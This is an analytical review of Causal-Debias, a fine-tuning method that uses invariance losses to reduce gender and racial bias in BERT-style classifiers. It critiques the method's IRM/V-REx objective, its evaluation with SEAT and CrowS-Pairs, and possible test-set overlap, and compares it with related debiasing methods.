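Zhou and colleagues call their objective an invariant risk minimisation (IRM) loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, which requires training data from several environments whose spurious correlations differ. The model learns a representation Φ of the text and a classifier w that uses it. IRM minimises the average risk subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e.

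This is hard to solve directly, so the usual version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment:

λ × ‖∇ Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖², with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling all the model's scores up or down would reduce the risk in that environment. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when a review mentions a woman and "negative" otherwise. This rule is right for 90% of reviews in one environment and 60% in another of the same size. Ordinary training would produce a confidence of 75%, which is too low for the first environment and too high for the second. The gradients are about −0.165 and +0.165, so the penalty, which is the squared gradient, is about 0.027 in each. If a classifier used only the evaluative wording, the right confidence would be the same in both environments and the penalty would be zero.

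In this example, ignoring the mention of a woman raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.69, so the weight λ must be about 5 before ignoring it gives a lower total loss than the 75% rule. Researchers often use much larger weights. When *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) ran IRM on images for comparison, it set the weight to 91,257 and introduced the penalty after 190 of the 500 training steps.

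Causal-Debias contains no gradient penalty. Its loss is instead a case of V-REx, the variance version of risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*:

V-REx = sum of the risks + β × variance of the risks.

With two groups, the sum is twice the mean, so setting β to 2 and dividing by 2 gives exactly the mean plus the variance. Causal-Debias therefore uses V-REx with a fixed and rather small β. Krueger and colleagues treat β as tunable and show results for β = 100 in an experiment on coloured digits. Weights from different tasks are not directly comparable, but a developer using Causal-Debias cannot adjust β separately.

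The two objectives also fail in different circumstances. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish a group the model has learned badly from one whose examples are inherently harder. It can therefore worsen predictions for the easier group to equalise the risks. Swapped pairs avoid this problem because both groups contain the same reviews, but retrieved sentences may reintroduce it.

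Krueger and colleagues note that some researchers define fairness as equal risk across groups, such as men and women. By that definition, V-REx's variance term is worth having even if we learn nothing about causes from it. But the classifier that added 0.2 for every woman would also count as fair by that definition.

### What can two gender groups identify?

IRM is supposed to find the causal features without being told what they are. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how many environments this takes. In their model, the causal features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between d non-causal features and the label varies. If the data and the representation are linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the best solution under IRM uses non-causal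 features and has a lower risk than the right predictor.

A combination of non-causal features can look invariant. Suppose mentions of women predict a positive label with strength 3 in one environment and 1 in the other, while exclamation marks have strengths 1 and 3. If both features are equally noisy, their sum has strength 4 in both environments, and IRM cannot distinguish it from a causal feature. A third environment in which both strengths were 1 would reveal the difference, because the sum would have strength 2 there.

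By this result, two environments can rule out at most one non-causal dimension. Gender in text involves more than one, because it includes pronouns, first names, family terms and whatever tends to accompany them, such as a film's genre.

Swapped data are also less informative than the environments in the theorem, across which non-causal features must vary in how well they predict the label. A swap changes only the words on the list, so if reviews of horror films are mostly negative in the male versions, they are equally negative in the female versions, and genre looks invariant. The same is true of exclamation marks, directors' names and any gendered word missing from the list. Retrieved sentences may add some variation, but they are not designed to provide the kind the theorem needs.

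No such theorem is necessary for the words on the list, because the developer has already declared them non-causal and intervened on them directly. The causal knowledge in Causal-Debias comes from these word lists. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as one module that extracts the causal factor and another that predicts the label from it, but their losses apply only to the combined model, and no step outputs the causal factor.

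Even for a listed word, comparing risks across two settings may not be enough to detect a bias. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the causal predictor in a linear system with squared error if the environments include three different interventions on each variable. Two are not enough because a wrong predictor can have the same risk at both. For example, a model might add b to its score for a woman and subtract b for a man. The squared error rises by b² in both cases, so the risks are equal whatever b is. A third version with gender-neutral words wouldn't have this added error, so the risks would differ unless b was zero. This suggests adding a neutral version of each sentence, though the theorem doesn't directly cover a neural classifier.

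More environments would not solve every problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which two environments contain enough information to find the invariant predictors, but a practical form of IRM still fails because it uses a different definition of invariance. For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the non-causal features on nearly all the training data but relies on them almost everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, so the training data provide little reason to reject it. They extend the result to variance penalties like the one in V-REx. They prove that such a predictor exists but not that training would find it, so the result shows a missing guarantee more than a likely failure.

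A more practical worry is that large models can fit their training data almost perfectly. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the IRMv1 penalty cannot distinguish between solutions that reach zero training loss. The variance penalty has the same limitation, since risks that are all zero are also equal. A pretrained model fine-tuned for several passes over the same reviews may come close to zero loss, where the penalty has little effect.

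### IRM on a language task

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRMv1 on natural language inference in increasingly realistic settings. Its experiments always used two training environments, as Causal-Debias does for gender, but their environments differed in the strength of the spurious correlation.

They began with an artificial task in which the "sentences" were single letters and an extra letter indicated the correct label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the test data reversed this pattern, ordinary training got every answer wrong and IRM got every answer right, as expected from the theory.

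Next they fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a large set of real sentence pairs, after adding a marker to each hypothesis. The marker matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes a model trained without markers for comparison.

| Marker matches the label in the test data | No markers in training | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
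| 80% of the time | 90.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| 33% of the time | 89.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Never | 88.9 | 79.2 | 83.5 |

IRM reduced the model's reliance on the marker but did not eliminate it. In the hardest test, IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost. Ordinary training had also lost less accuracy than in the artificial task, because BERT had learned a good deal about the sentences as well as the marker.

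The gains were again small for biases that occur naturally in the data, such as word overlap, and they varied a lot with the random starting point. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM tends to beat ordinary training only when the bias is strong, the bias affects many examples and the training set is large. Ordinary training did better otherwise. Gendered words in film reviews may well affect too few examples, since many SST-2 sentences are short fragments that mention nobody.

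V-REx also had a large advantage over ordinary training on a purpose-built test but not on standard tests. Krueger and colleagues obtained 68.7% accuracy with V-REx and 17.1% with ordinary training on digits whose colours predicted the label in training but were misleading in testing. In a suite of image tests where settings were chosen without using the test data, V-REx and ordinary training scored 52.1% and 52.0% on coloured digits, and 66.7% and 67.5% on pictures of everyday objects. The record of invariant learning elsewhere therefore provides little support for Causal-Debias, though a variance penalty may still help with gender, where swapping provides much more direct information.

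### From CauDebias to a two-stage pipeline

An earlier version of the method, CauDebias, appeared in a two-page paper by members of the same team. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization*, also select sentences, swap the attribute words and search outside corpora. Their invariance loss is a single Wasserstein distance,

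D(P_task, P_retrieved),

between the model's predictions for the task sentences, swapped copies included, and its predictions for the retrieved ones. It has no variance term, and it needs no labels for the retrieved sentences.

However, this loss never compares men with women. The task set contains both versions of each sentence, and the retrieved set can also contain both genders, so a model that favours women equally in both sets can have a distance of zero. The loss also penalises an unbiased model if the retrieved sentences are more positive than the task sentences. The group-indexed risks in Causal-Debias improve on this, at least if the developer sorts the sentences by gender.

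Mao and colleagues report an average gender SEAT score of 0.13 for BERT over three tasks, compared with 0.14 for Auto-Debias and 0.15 for FairFil. But the Auto-Debias and FairFil scores match those that Zhou and colleagues list for these methods before fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues therefore seem to compare a fine-tuned model with models that had not been fine-tuned, which makes the small advantage hard to interpret.

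*Biases Mitigation and Expressiveness Preservation in Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the group, moves part of the debiasing into a separate stage before task training. The first stage debiases the pretrained model with prefix-tuning, a parameter-efficient method similar to prompt tuning. One term in the loss reduces bias, and another preserves the relative distances between words so that the model keeps its knowledge of language. The second stage trains the model on the task, with interventions across demographic groups to make its predictions invariant.

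Yu and colleagues justify this design by arguing that updating all the weights is slow and can damage the model's general abilities, and that debiasing only the pretrained model ignores the bias that the task brings back. The extra stage also covers inherited stereotypes, which the Causal-Debias graph leaves out. They report less bias from both sources on three tasks. It is unclear how well the effect of the first stage lasts through the second, given how little the frozen modules in PEFTDebias helped on the occupation task.

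### Better counterfactuals

All these versions depend on word swapping, which can produce false or odd sentences. For example, a Wikipedia sentence in Zhou and colleagues' corpora counts Irish poetry among the oldest vernacular poetry in Europe. Their word pairs for racial bias change "Europe" to "Africa", which makes the sentence false. English pronouns are also hard to swap, because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her film" but to "him" in "I saw her". Zhou and colleagues point out that languages such as Spanish and German are harder still, since many words have masculine and feminine forms.

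Word lists are also incomplete. Swapping "he" and "she" does not change a name like "Sachs" unless the name is on the list, and it treats gender as binary. Zhou and colleagues suggest prompting a model for more biased words, or finding a way to debias it using its internal knowledge instead of outside corpora.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that training on text with swapped gendered words, which is often artificial, pulls a model away from natural language and so makes it worse at predicting words. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gendered words as usual, then has a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each sentence with more context.

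A filter removes rewrites that are ambiguous to the smaller model, which is the one to be debiased. For each rewrite, the method samples several paraphrases and groups those that imply one another. It then computes the semantic entropy, which is low when nearly all the paraphrases share one meaning and high when they spread over several. Parihar and colleagues discard the 30% of rewrites with the highest entropy and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

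They tested the method on five models, and the table gives the results for two. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one. On the two bias tests, 50% means no preference.

| | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, word swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
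| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, word swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA clearly preserves language ability better than plain word swapping, lowering BERT's score by about one point rather than more than 11. It reduces bias only slightly more than swapping does, and on CrowS-Pairs swapping gave GPT-2 the better score, although Parihar and colleagues say their method does better on every intrinsic measure. It also overtakes swapping only after about 75 to 85 passes over the data. When they fine-tuned the debiased models on tasks and measured bias in the models' decisions, Context-CDA did better than swapping for BERT on one of three tests and about as well on the other two. For GPT-2, the two methods did about equally well on all three.

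Rewriting also loses the main causal advantage of a swap, which is that only the gendered words change. A rewritten review may differ in tone, detail and length, and the larger model may add its own stereotypes. The filter could make this worse if counter-stereotypical sentences are harder for the smaller model to interpret, because it would discard the most useful examples. Parihar and colleagues accept that the filter may remove valuable complex sentences, and suggest that people check the output.

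Context-CDA debiases the model before task training, so using it in Causal-Debias would require some changes. A developer could keep the plain swaps for the invariance loss, where the two versions must match, and add variety with the rewrites instead of retrieved sentences. Because each rewrite would start from a labelled sentence, its label would be easier to justify than that of a sentence found on Reddit, provided someone checked that the label still applied after the rewriting.

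## How well does Causal-Debias work, and do the bias measures show it?

Causal-Debias lowered the bias score in every experiment Zhou and colleagues reported, usually with little loss of accuracy. But they measured bias only in the model's sentence vectors and word probabilities, so their results don't show whether a film-review classifier trained this way treats "he" and "she" alike.

### Results on three tasks

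For gender bias, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, CoLA and QNLI. For racial bias, they used BERT and a smaller version of ALBERT. They trained each model for five passes over the data and say they averaged five runs.

Each cell below gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for Causal-Debias. Task scores are percentages of correct answers, except on CoLA, where the score is a correlation with the right answers (0 for guessing, 100 for a perfect model).

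| | SEAT, SST-2 | SEAT, CoLA | SEAT, QNLI | Task score, SST-2 | Task score, CoLA | Task score, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 92.7 / 92.9 | 57.6 / 58.1 | 91.3 / 91.6 |
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 92.6 / 92.9 | 58.5 / 57.1 | 91.3 / 91.6 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.41 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.06 | 94.8 / 93.9 | 57.6 / 54.1 | 92.8 / 92.9 |
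| Race, BERT | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.11 | 92.7 / 92.9 | 57.6 / 57.1 | 91.3 / 91.6 |
| Race, ALBERT | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 92.6 / 91.9 | 58.5 / 59.6 | 92.2 / 92.5 |

All 15 SEAT scores fell. The largest drop was for RoBERTa on QNLI, from 0.48 to 0.06, and the smallest was for race bias in ALBERT on CoLA, from 0.19 to 0.16. On CrowS-Pairs, which Zhou and colleagues ran only for BERT on SST-2, Causal-Debias scored 48.94% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.18%.

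Causal-Debias sometimes had little or no lead over rival methods. On CoLA with BERT, its bias score was 0.11, against 0.12 for FairFil. On CoLA with ALBERT, it tied with plain word swapping (CDA) at 0.16, though CDA had a lower task score (53.1 against 57.1). For race, the only rival method in the comparison was Auto-Debias.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't sacrifice task performance. Ten of the 15 task scores did rise slightly. The clearest exception is RoBERTa, which lost 3.5 points on CoLA. Word swapping may be a poor fit for that task, because a wrongly swapped pronoun can make a sentence ungrammatical while its label stays "grammatical". But BERT gained half a point on CoLA under gender debiasing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

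The tables give averages over five runs but don't show how much the runs varied, so it is hard to know which of these differences are real. By contrast, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) debiased each model ten times from different random starting points and tested whether the change in SST-2 accuracy was statistically significant.

The tables also contain mistakes. In three places, the printed change doesn't match the scores beside it. For example, the race score of untreated ALBERT falls from 0.46 to 0.29 on SST-2, a drop of 0.17, but the table gives 0.06. All three mismatches are in results for other methods or untreated models. However, Causal-Debias's task scores for ALBERT under gender debiasing are identical to its scores for BERT under race debiasing on all three tasks (92.9, 57.1 and 91.6). This could be a coincidence, but a copying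 error seems more likely, which would mean that one of the two rows has no reliable task scores.

### Causal loss or added data?

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them, on SST-2 only. All the versions kept the swapped sentences. The four combinations of the invariance loss and the retrieved sentences form a small grid:

| | Without the invariance loss | With the invariance loss |
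|---|---|---|
| Swapped sentences only | Less biased than with the loss | Most biased of the four |
| Swapped and retrieved sentences | Lower accuracy than either version beside or above it | Full method: SEAT 0.11, accuracy 92.9% |

They conclude that the outside corpora contribute most to debiasing. But in the top row, where the invariance loss had only swapped sentences to work on, the model was more biased with the loss than without it. The difference may be noise, and it isn't evidence that the loss removes bias by itself.

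Zhou and colleagues instead credit the loss mainly with preserving accuracy. The retrieved sentences made the classifier less accurate, presumably because they brought in unrelated content, and the loss made up for that drop. This is useful, but it is different from blocking the path between gender and the label.

The earlier version of the method, whose loss had no variance term, allows another rough comparison. Mao and colleagues reported average gender SEAT scores over the three tasks of 0.13 for BERT, 0.17 for ALBERT and 0.15 for RoBERTa; the averages for Causal-Debias are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.11. The redesigned loss may explain some of the improvement for ALBERT and RoBERTa, but BERT's score barely changed.

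The experiment lacks a control with the same number of extra sentences, chosen either at random or to contain no gendered words. Without one, it is unclear whether the retrieved sentences help because they represent the groups more fully, as the causal account requires, or because more varied training text changes the scores anyway. The second explanation is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning often lowered the scores of untreated models too.

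*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) used a control of this kind on newer models. It compared Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning on debiased text and on text that had not been debiased. Debiasing had inconsistent effects, and much of the apparent improvement on standard bias tests may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

The evidence for Causal-Debias supports adding varied data during task training more than it supports the causal loss. Swapping words is itself a causal intervention, but CDA had used it for years before Causal-Debias appeared.

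### Could the model have trained on its test sentences?

The outside corpora include 10,000 film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they removed SST-2's validation and test sentences, which a search for similar sentences would easily find.

If the retrieved sentences included some of the reserved ones, the model would have trained on part of its evaluation data. SST-2 has 872 validation sentences and about 1,820 test sentences, so BERT's gain from 92.7% to 92.9% amounts to about two validation sentences or four test sentences. Even a tiny overlap could account for that gain. Overlap could also have hurt accuracy if the retrieved sentences received wrong labels.

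This affects only the claim about SST-2 accuracy. SEAT and CrowS-Pairs use their own sentences, and the treebank has no special connection with CoLA or QNLI. A developer repeating the experiment could resolve this by removing from the outside corpora every sentence that also appears in the held-out sets.

### How low is a SEAT score of 0.11?

SEAT scores for the same model differ so much between papers that a score of 0.11 means little outside the paper it comes from. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran the six gender tests on BERT and several debiased versions. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) lists scores for the same debiasing methods and for Auto-Debias. None of these models had been trained on a task yet.

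| | Zhou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues | *A Heuristic Perspective* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CDA | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dropout | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | not tested | 0.67 |

The last two columns agree so closely that the newer paper probably took most of its figures from the older one, so they shouldn't count as independent measurements. The ranking of the methods still differs between columns. CDA makes BERT less biased in the first column and more biased in the others. Auto-Debias is the best method in the first column, but in the last it is slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Different versions of the models, or different ways of reducing a sentence to one vector, might explain these differences.

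The race scores have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues give BERT an original race score of 0.23 and cite Meade and colleagues as the source, who report 0.62. Part of the gap could come from the choice of tests, since Zhou and colleagues average five, while Meade and colleagues used a set of seven, according to *GRADIEND* (2025).

Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided the researchers treated every model in the same way. The fall from 0.29 to 0.11 for BERT on SST-2 is therefore better evidence than the score of 0.11 alone. Results for GPT-2 suggest that a score of 0.11 doesn't mean a model is nearly free of stereotypes. Meade and colleagues found an average of 0.11 for untreated GPT-2, with no statistically significant association in any of the six tests, yet the model preferred the stereotyped option in 62.7% of the gender items in StereoSet and 56.9% of those in CrowS-Pairs.

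The tests can also give conflicting results about whether a method has changed anything. When Meade and colleagues applied CDA to GPT-2, its SEAT average rose from 0.11 to 0.48, while its CrowS-Pairs score stayed at 56.87%. They take SEAT's failure to detect bias in GPT-2 as a reason to doubt its reliability.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and calls SEAT ineffective for BERT, partly because four of the six tests found no significant bias in a debiased BERT. That is weak evidence against the test, because successful debiasing would produce the same result. The paper also found that scores change erratically when the template sentences contain more context, which is stronger evidence. If an association depends on whether the sentence is "This is Katie." or something slightly longer, the score is little evidence of how the model handles film reviews.

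Causal-Debias might reduce bias only for the terms on its list. Half of the gender tests use names instead of terms such as "he" and "she", so separate scores would have shown how far the effect extends beyond the list, but Zhou and colleagues give only averages over six tests.

### Two sets of CrowS-Pairs

A more basic problem with the CrowS-Pairs scores is that the "before" and "after" figures probably come from different sentences. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a measure of gender bias. Their scores before fine-tuning are 57.25 for BERT, 56.11 for CDA, 55.34 for dropout and 52.29 for Sent-Debias. All four match the scores that Meade and colleagues obtained on the 262 gender pairs alone.

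The scores after fine-tuning can't come from those 262 pairs. One score is 48.94%, but 128 of 262 pairs would give 48.85% and 129 would give 49.24%. The score does match 738 of the full 1,508 pairs, and the other seven scores after fine-tuning also match whole numbers of pairs out of 1,508. Averages of five runs would rarely do that, so the scores look like single runs on the full set, which covers nine kinds of bias.

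If so, the rises and falls on this test, including the movement reported for Auto-Debias, may come more from the change of sentences than from fine-tuning. The comparison of Causal-Debias with ordinary fine-tuning is still valid, because both scores were measured after training. They differ by 64 pairs out of 1,508. With that many pairs, sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so 48.94% is indistinguishable from 50%, while 53.18% is a little above it. This is modest evidence of less stereotyping overall, not of less gender stereotyping specifically.

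A score near 50% can also come from a model that has become worse at predicting words. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect 50%. The risk is greater after fine-tuning, which trains the network to classify reviews and no longer trains it to fill in words. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they obtained word probabilities from the fine-tuned classifier, and they don't report a measure of its remaining language ability, such as StereoSet's language score.

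CrowS-Pairs is even less stable on small subsets. Only 105 of its pairs are about religion, and Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's score on them from 62.86% to 35.24%. Meade and colleagues suspect that such swings are due to the small number of pairs, and they warn against relying on CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet alone. Both tests are also limited because North American crowdworkers wrote them.

### Are the decisions fairer?

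Causal-Debias is supposed to make a classifier's predictions independent of gender when the evaluative wording stays the same. The obvious test is to swap the gendered words in held-out reviews and count how many predictions change. Zhou and colleagues measured overall accuracy on the task, but they measured bias only outside the task. They don't report a swap test or compare accuracy on sentences about men with accuracy on sentences about women.

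This matters because the two kinds of bias do not always change together, as Steed and colleagues found with online biographies. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues reported the problem in a 2021 paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Zhou and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that unwanted associations return in fine-tuning, but rely on two intrinsic measures to show that their method prevents this.

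The link between intrinsic measures and bias on a task may be stronger than that title suggests. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reviews several studies that found weak correlations in masked models such as BERT. It also cites one that attributes this to mismatched measures and another that suggests redesigned intrinsic tests could predict bias on a task. Sivakumar and colleagues later found very high correlations when they used the same measure before and after prompting. A good intrinsic test is therefore possible in principle, but these findings do not show that SEAT, which compares names and concepts in template sentences, predicts fairness in film reviews.

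Suitable tests of a model's decisions already existed when Causal-Debias appeared, and *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes three. Bias-in-Bios is the occupation task that Steed and colleagues used. Bias-NLI uses pairs of sentences that only a stereotype about gender and occupation would connect, and measures how often the model correctly answers "neutral". The third adapts a test of sentence similarity. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023), published in the same month as Causal-Debias, reported results on the first two. Its comparison figures came from the paper on MABEL, one of the methods Zhou and colleagues tested.

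*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) gives the best clue to how Causal-Debias might perform on such a task. It applied ordinary CDA while fine-tuning BERT and ALBERT on the biographies, and measured two gaps in the true positive rate. The causal gap compares predictions for the same biography with the gender changed, while the statistical gap compares real biographies of women and men.

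CDA brought the causal gap to almost zero in every occupation, but it didn't significantly reduce the statistical gap. As in the earlier CV example, a swap leaves the person's work history unchanged. Under-sampling and re-weighting the data reduced both gaps, but they reduced the causal gap less than CDA did. On Jigsaw, methods aimed at one kind of gap made the other worse.

Causal-Debias also swaps words and keeps the label, so it would probably do well on the causal gap and poorly on the statistical one. Doing well on the causal gap would be a real achievement and a fair test of the theory, since the theory predicts an improvement only there. The similarity also suggests that plain CDA might achieve most of that improvement. The same experiments support debiasing during task training in general, because an ALBERT model debiased beforehand showed larger gaps of both kinds than one trained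 on swapped biographies.

Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section than in their conclusion. They write that good scores on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs should not count as complete removal of bias. They note that MABEL avoided SEAT, and they call for a more general and reliable measure. They also acknowledge that their experiments cover only English, treat gender and race as binary, and ignore people who face more than one kind of bias. They urge practitioners to be "very cautious" about using the method.

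### Later comparisons

Independent replications of Causal-Debias are hard to find, although its developers released their code. Much of the later commentary on it includes no new measurements. In their 2024 survey, Wu, Kuang and colleagues call the method pioneering and suggest applying it directly to pretraining. It isn't clear how that would work, because the method uses a task label to separate causal from non-causal factors, and general text has no such label.

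Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, call the method's assumption about causal factors "too strong" and say that it doesn't generalise well to other datasets. The first criticism is reasonable, because the method relies heavily on one factor fully determining the label. The second needs an experiment to support it, but they make it in a single sentence of their literature review.

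The only direct comparison comes from members of the original team. In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a method they call Fair-Gender. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of sentences about men and women, removed the pairs that suited a smaller model poorly, and used the rest to debias that model before any task training.

| | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Causal-Debias | 92.9 | 58.1 | 91.6 |
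| BERT, Fair-Gender | 93.0 | 60.0 | 91.3 |
| ALBERT, Causal-Debias | 92.9 | 57.1 | 91.6 |
| ALBERT, Fair-Gender | 93.7 | 58.7 | 92.5 |

Fair-Gender has the higher task score in five of the six comparisons, but the Causal-Debias scores are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so Yu and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than rerun the method. They leave Causal-Debias out of their table of bias scores. They report a SEAT score of 0.07 for Fair-Gender with BERT, but compare it with scores that other methods obtained before task training. These results therefore don't show which method leaves less bias in the finished classifier, which is the bias Causal-Debias was developed to reduce.

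Later papers use different tests and models. *BATED* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) also debiases during task training, but it doesn't use lists of gendered words, and it evaluates its method by the fairness of decisions on three tasks. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier debiasing methods on Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, but does not include Causal-Debias. CrowS-Pairs is still one of its five bias tests.

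Results for Auto-Debias suggest that success on BERT may not carry over to large generative models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Auto-Debias to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The share of stereotyped choices on StereoSet's gender items rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, slightly further from the ideal of 50%. On a test of which pronoun goes with which occupation, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices narrowed only from 25.3 to 23.0 percentage points. Causal-Debias works differently, so these figures don't predict how it would do on such a model, but they make it unsafe to assume that its BERT results would hold.

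## How does the direction of causation decide the right training penalty?

Causal-Debias uses the same loss for every task. Veitch and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, because the predictions of a classifier that ignores an attribute such as gender have different statistical properties in the two cases. The wrong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy, and in one of their experiments it increased the dependence it was supposed to remove.

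### Votes and ratings

The property they want is counterfactual invariance. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with zero probability. Here X(z) is the counterfactual text with Z set to z. Checking the condition directly takes both versions of a text, and it is hard to turn an enthusiastic review into a disappointed one without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of invariance in ordinary data.

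Let X⊥ be the part of the text that Z does not affect. A classifier is invariant exactly when it uses only X⊥, and the way X⊥ relates to the label depends on how the data arose.

Sometimes the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, so the votes (Y) depend on the text. The unwanted attribute Z might be the review's sentiment, if the developer wants to find helpful reviews whether or not they praise the product:

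X⊥ → Y,  Z ⇠⇢ Y

Sometimes the label causes the text. A critic settles on a star rating (Y) and writes a review to explain it. Here Z might be the film's genre:

X⊥ ← Y,  Z ⇠⇢ Y

In both graphs, Z also affects the rest of the text, and the dashed arrow marks a correlation between Z and Y in which neither causes the other. Confounding can produce this correlation. For example, if people are more positive about books than about clothes, and book buyers are also more likely to click "helpful", then positive sentiment will correlate with helpful votes because both depend on the type of product. Selection can also produce it when the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on both Z and Y, as with the films that needed at least 100 reviews.

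### Two kinds of independence

Veitch and colleagues prove that every invariant classifier leaves one of these signatures:

- If the label causes the text, f(X) ⫫ Z | Y. Among texts with the same label, predictions are independent of the attribute.
- If the text causes the label and there is confounding but no selection, f(X) ⫫ Z. Predictions are independent of the attribute outright.
- If the text causes the label and there is selection but no confounding, f(X) ⫫ Z | Y again, provided the association is "purely spurious". This means that once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

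The proof traces the path between X⊥ and Z in each causal graph. When the label causes the text and U confounds Y and Z, the path is X⊥ ← Y ← U → Z, and conditioning on Y blocks it. When the text causes the label, the path is X⊥ → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider on this path, so X⊥ and Z are independent unless we condition on Y.

The two conditions usually conflict. In the earlier set of 1,000 film reviews, 90% of those mentioning a woman were positive, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose the ratings came first. A classifier that labels every review correctly satisfies f ⫫ Z | Y, but it violates f ⫫ Z because it predicts "positive" nine times as often when a review mentions a woman. To equalise the two rates, it would have to get at least 400 of the reviews wrong.

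The helpful votes show the opposite problem. Suppose there are 250 reviews of each kind:

| | Voted helpful | Not voted helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, favourable | 250 | 0 |
| Detailed, unfavourable | 150 | 100 |
| Brief, favourable | 100 | 150 |
| Brief, unfavourable | 0 | 250 |

A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review ignores sentiment and satisfies f ⫫ Z. But among the reviews that voters found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 71% of the favourable ones (250 of 350) and all 150 unfavourable ones. Penalising that difference would push the classifier towards using sentiment.

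### The matching penalties

To turn the signatures into penalties, Veitch and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of predictions by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be random predictions from one group, and b and b′ random predictions from the other. Then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

where the kernel k measures similarity. With the Gaussian kernel they used, k is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, predictions are as similar across groups as within them, and the MMD is zero.

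MMD also detects differences that comparing averages would miss. Suppose every prediction for one group is 0.5, while half the predictions for the other are 0.1 and half are 0.9. Both groups average 0.5. With a kernel width of 0.4, the average kernel value is 1 within the first group, 0.57 within the second and 0.61 between the two, so MMD² is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35.

For an attribute and a label with two values each, the penalties are

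marginal = MMD(predictions with Z = 0, predictions with Z = 1)

conditional = the same MMD among texts with Y = 0, plus the same MMD among texts with Y = 1.

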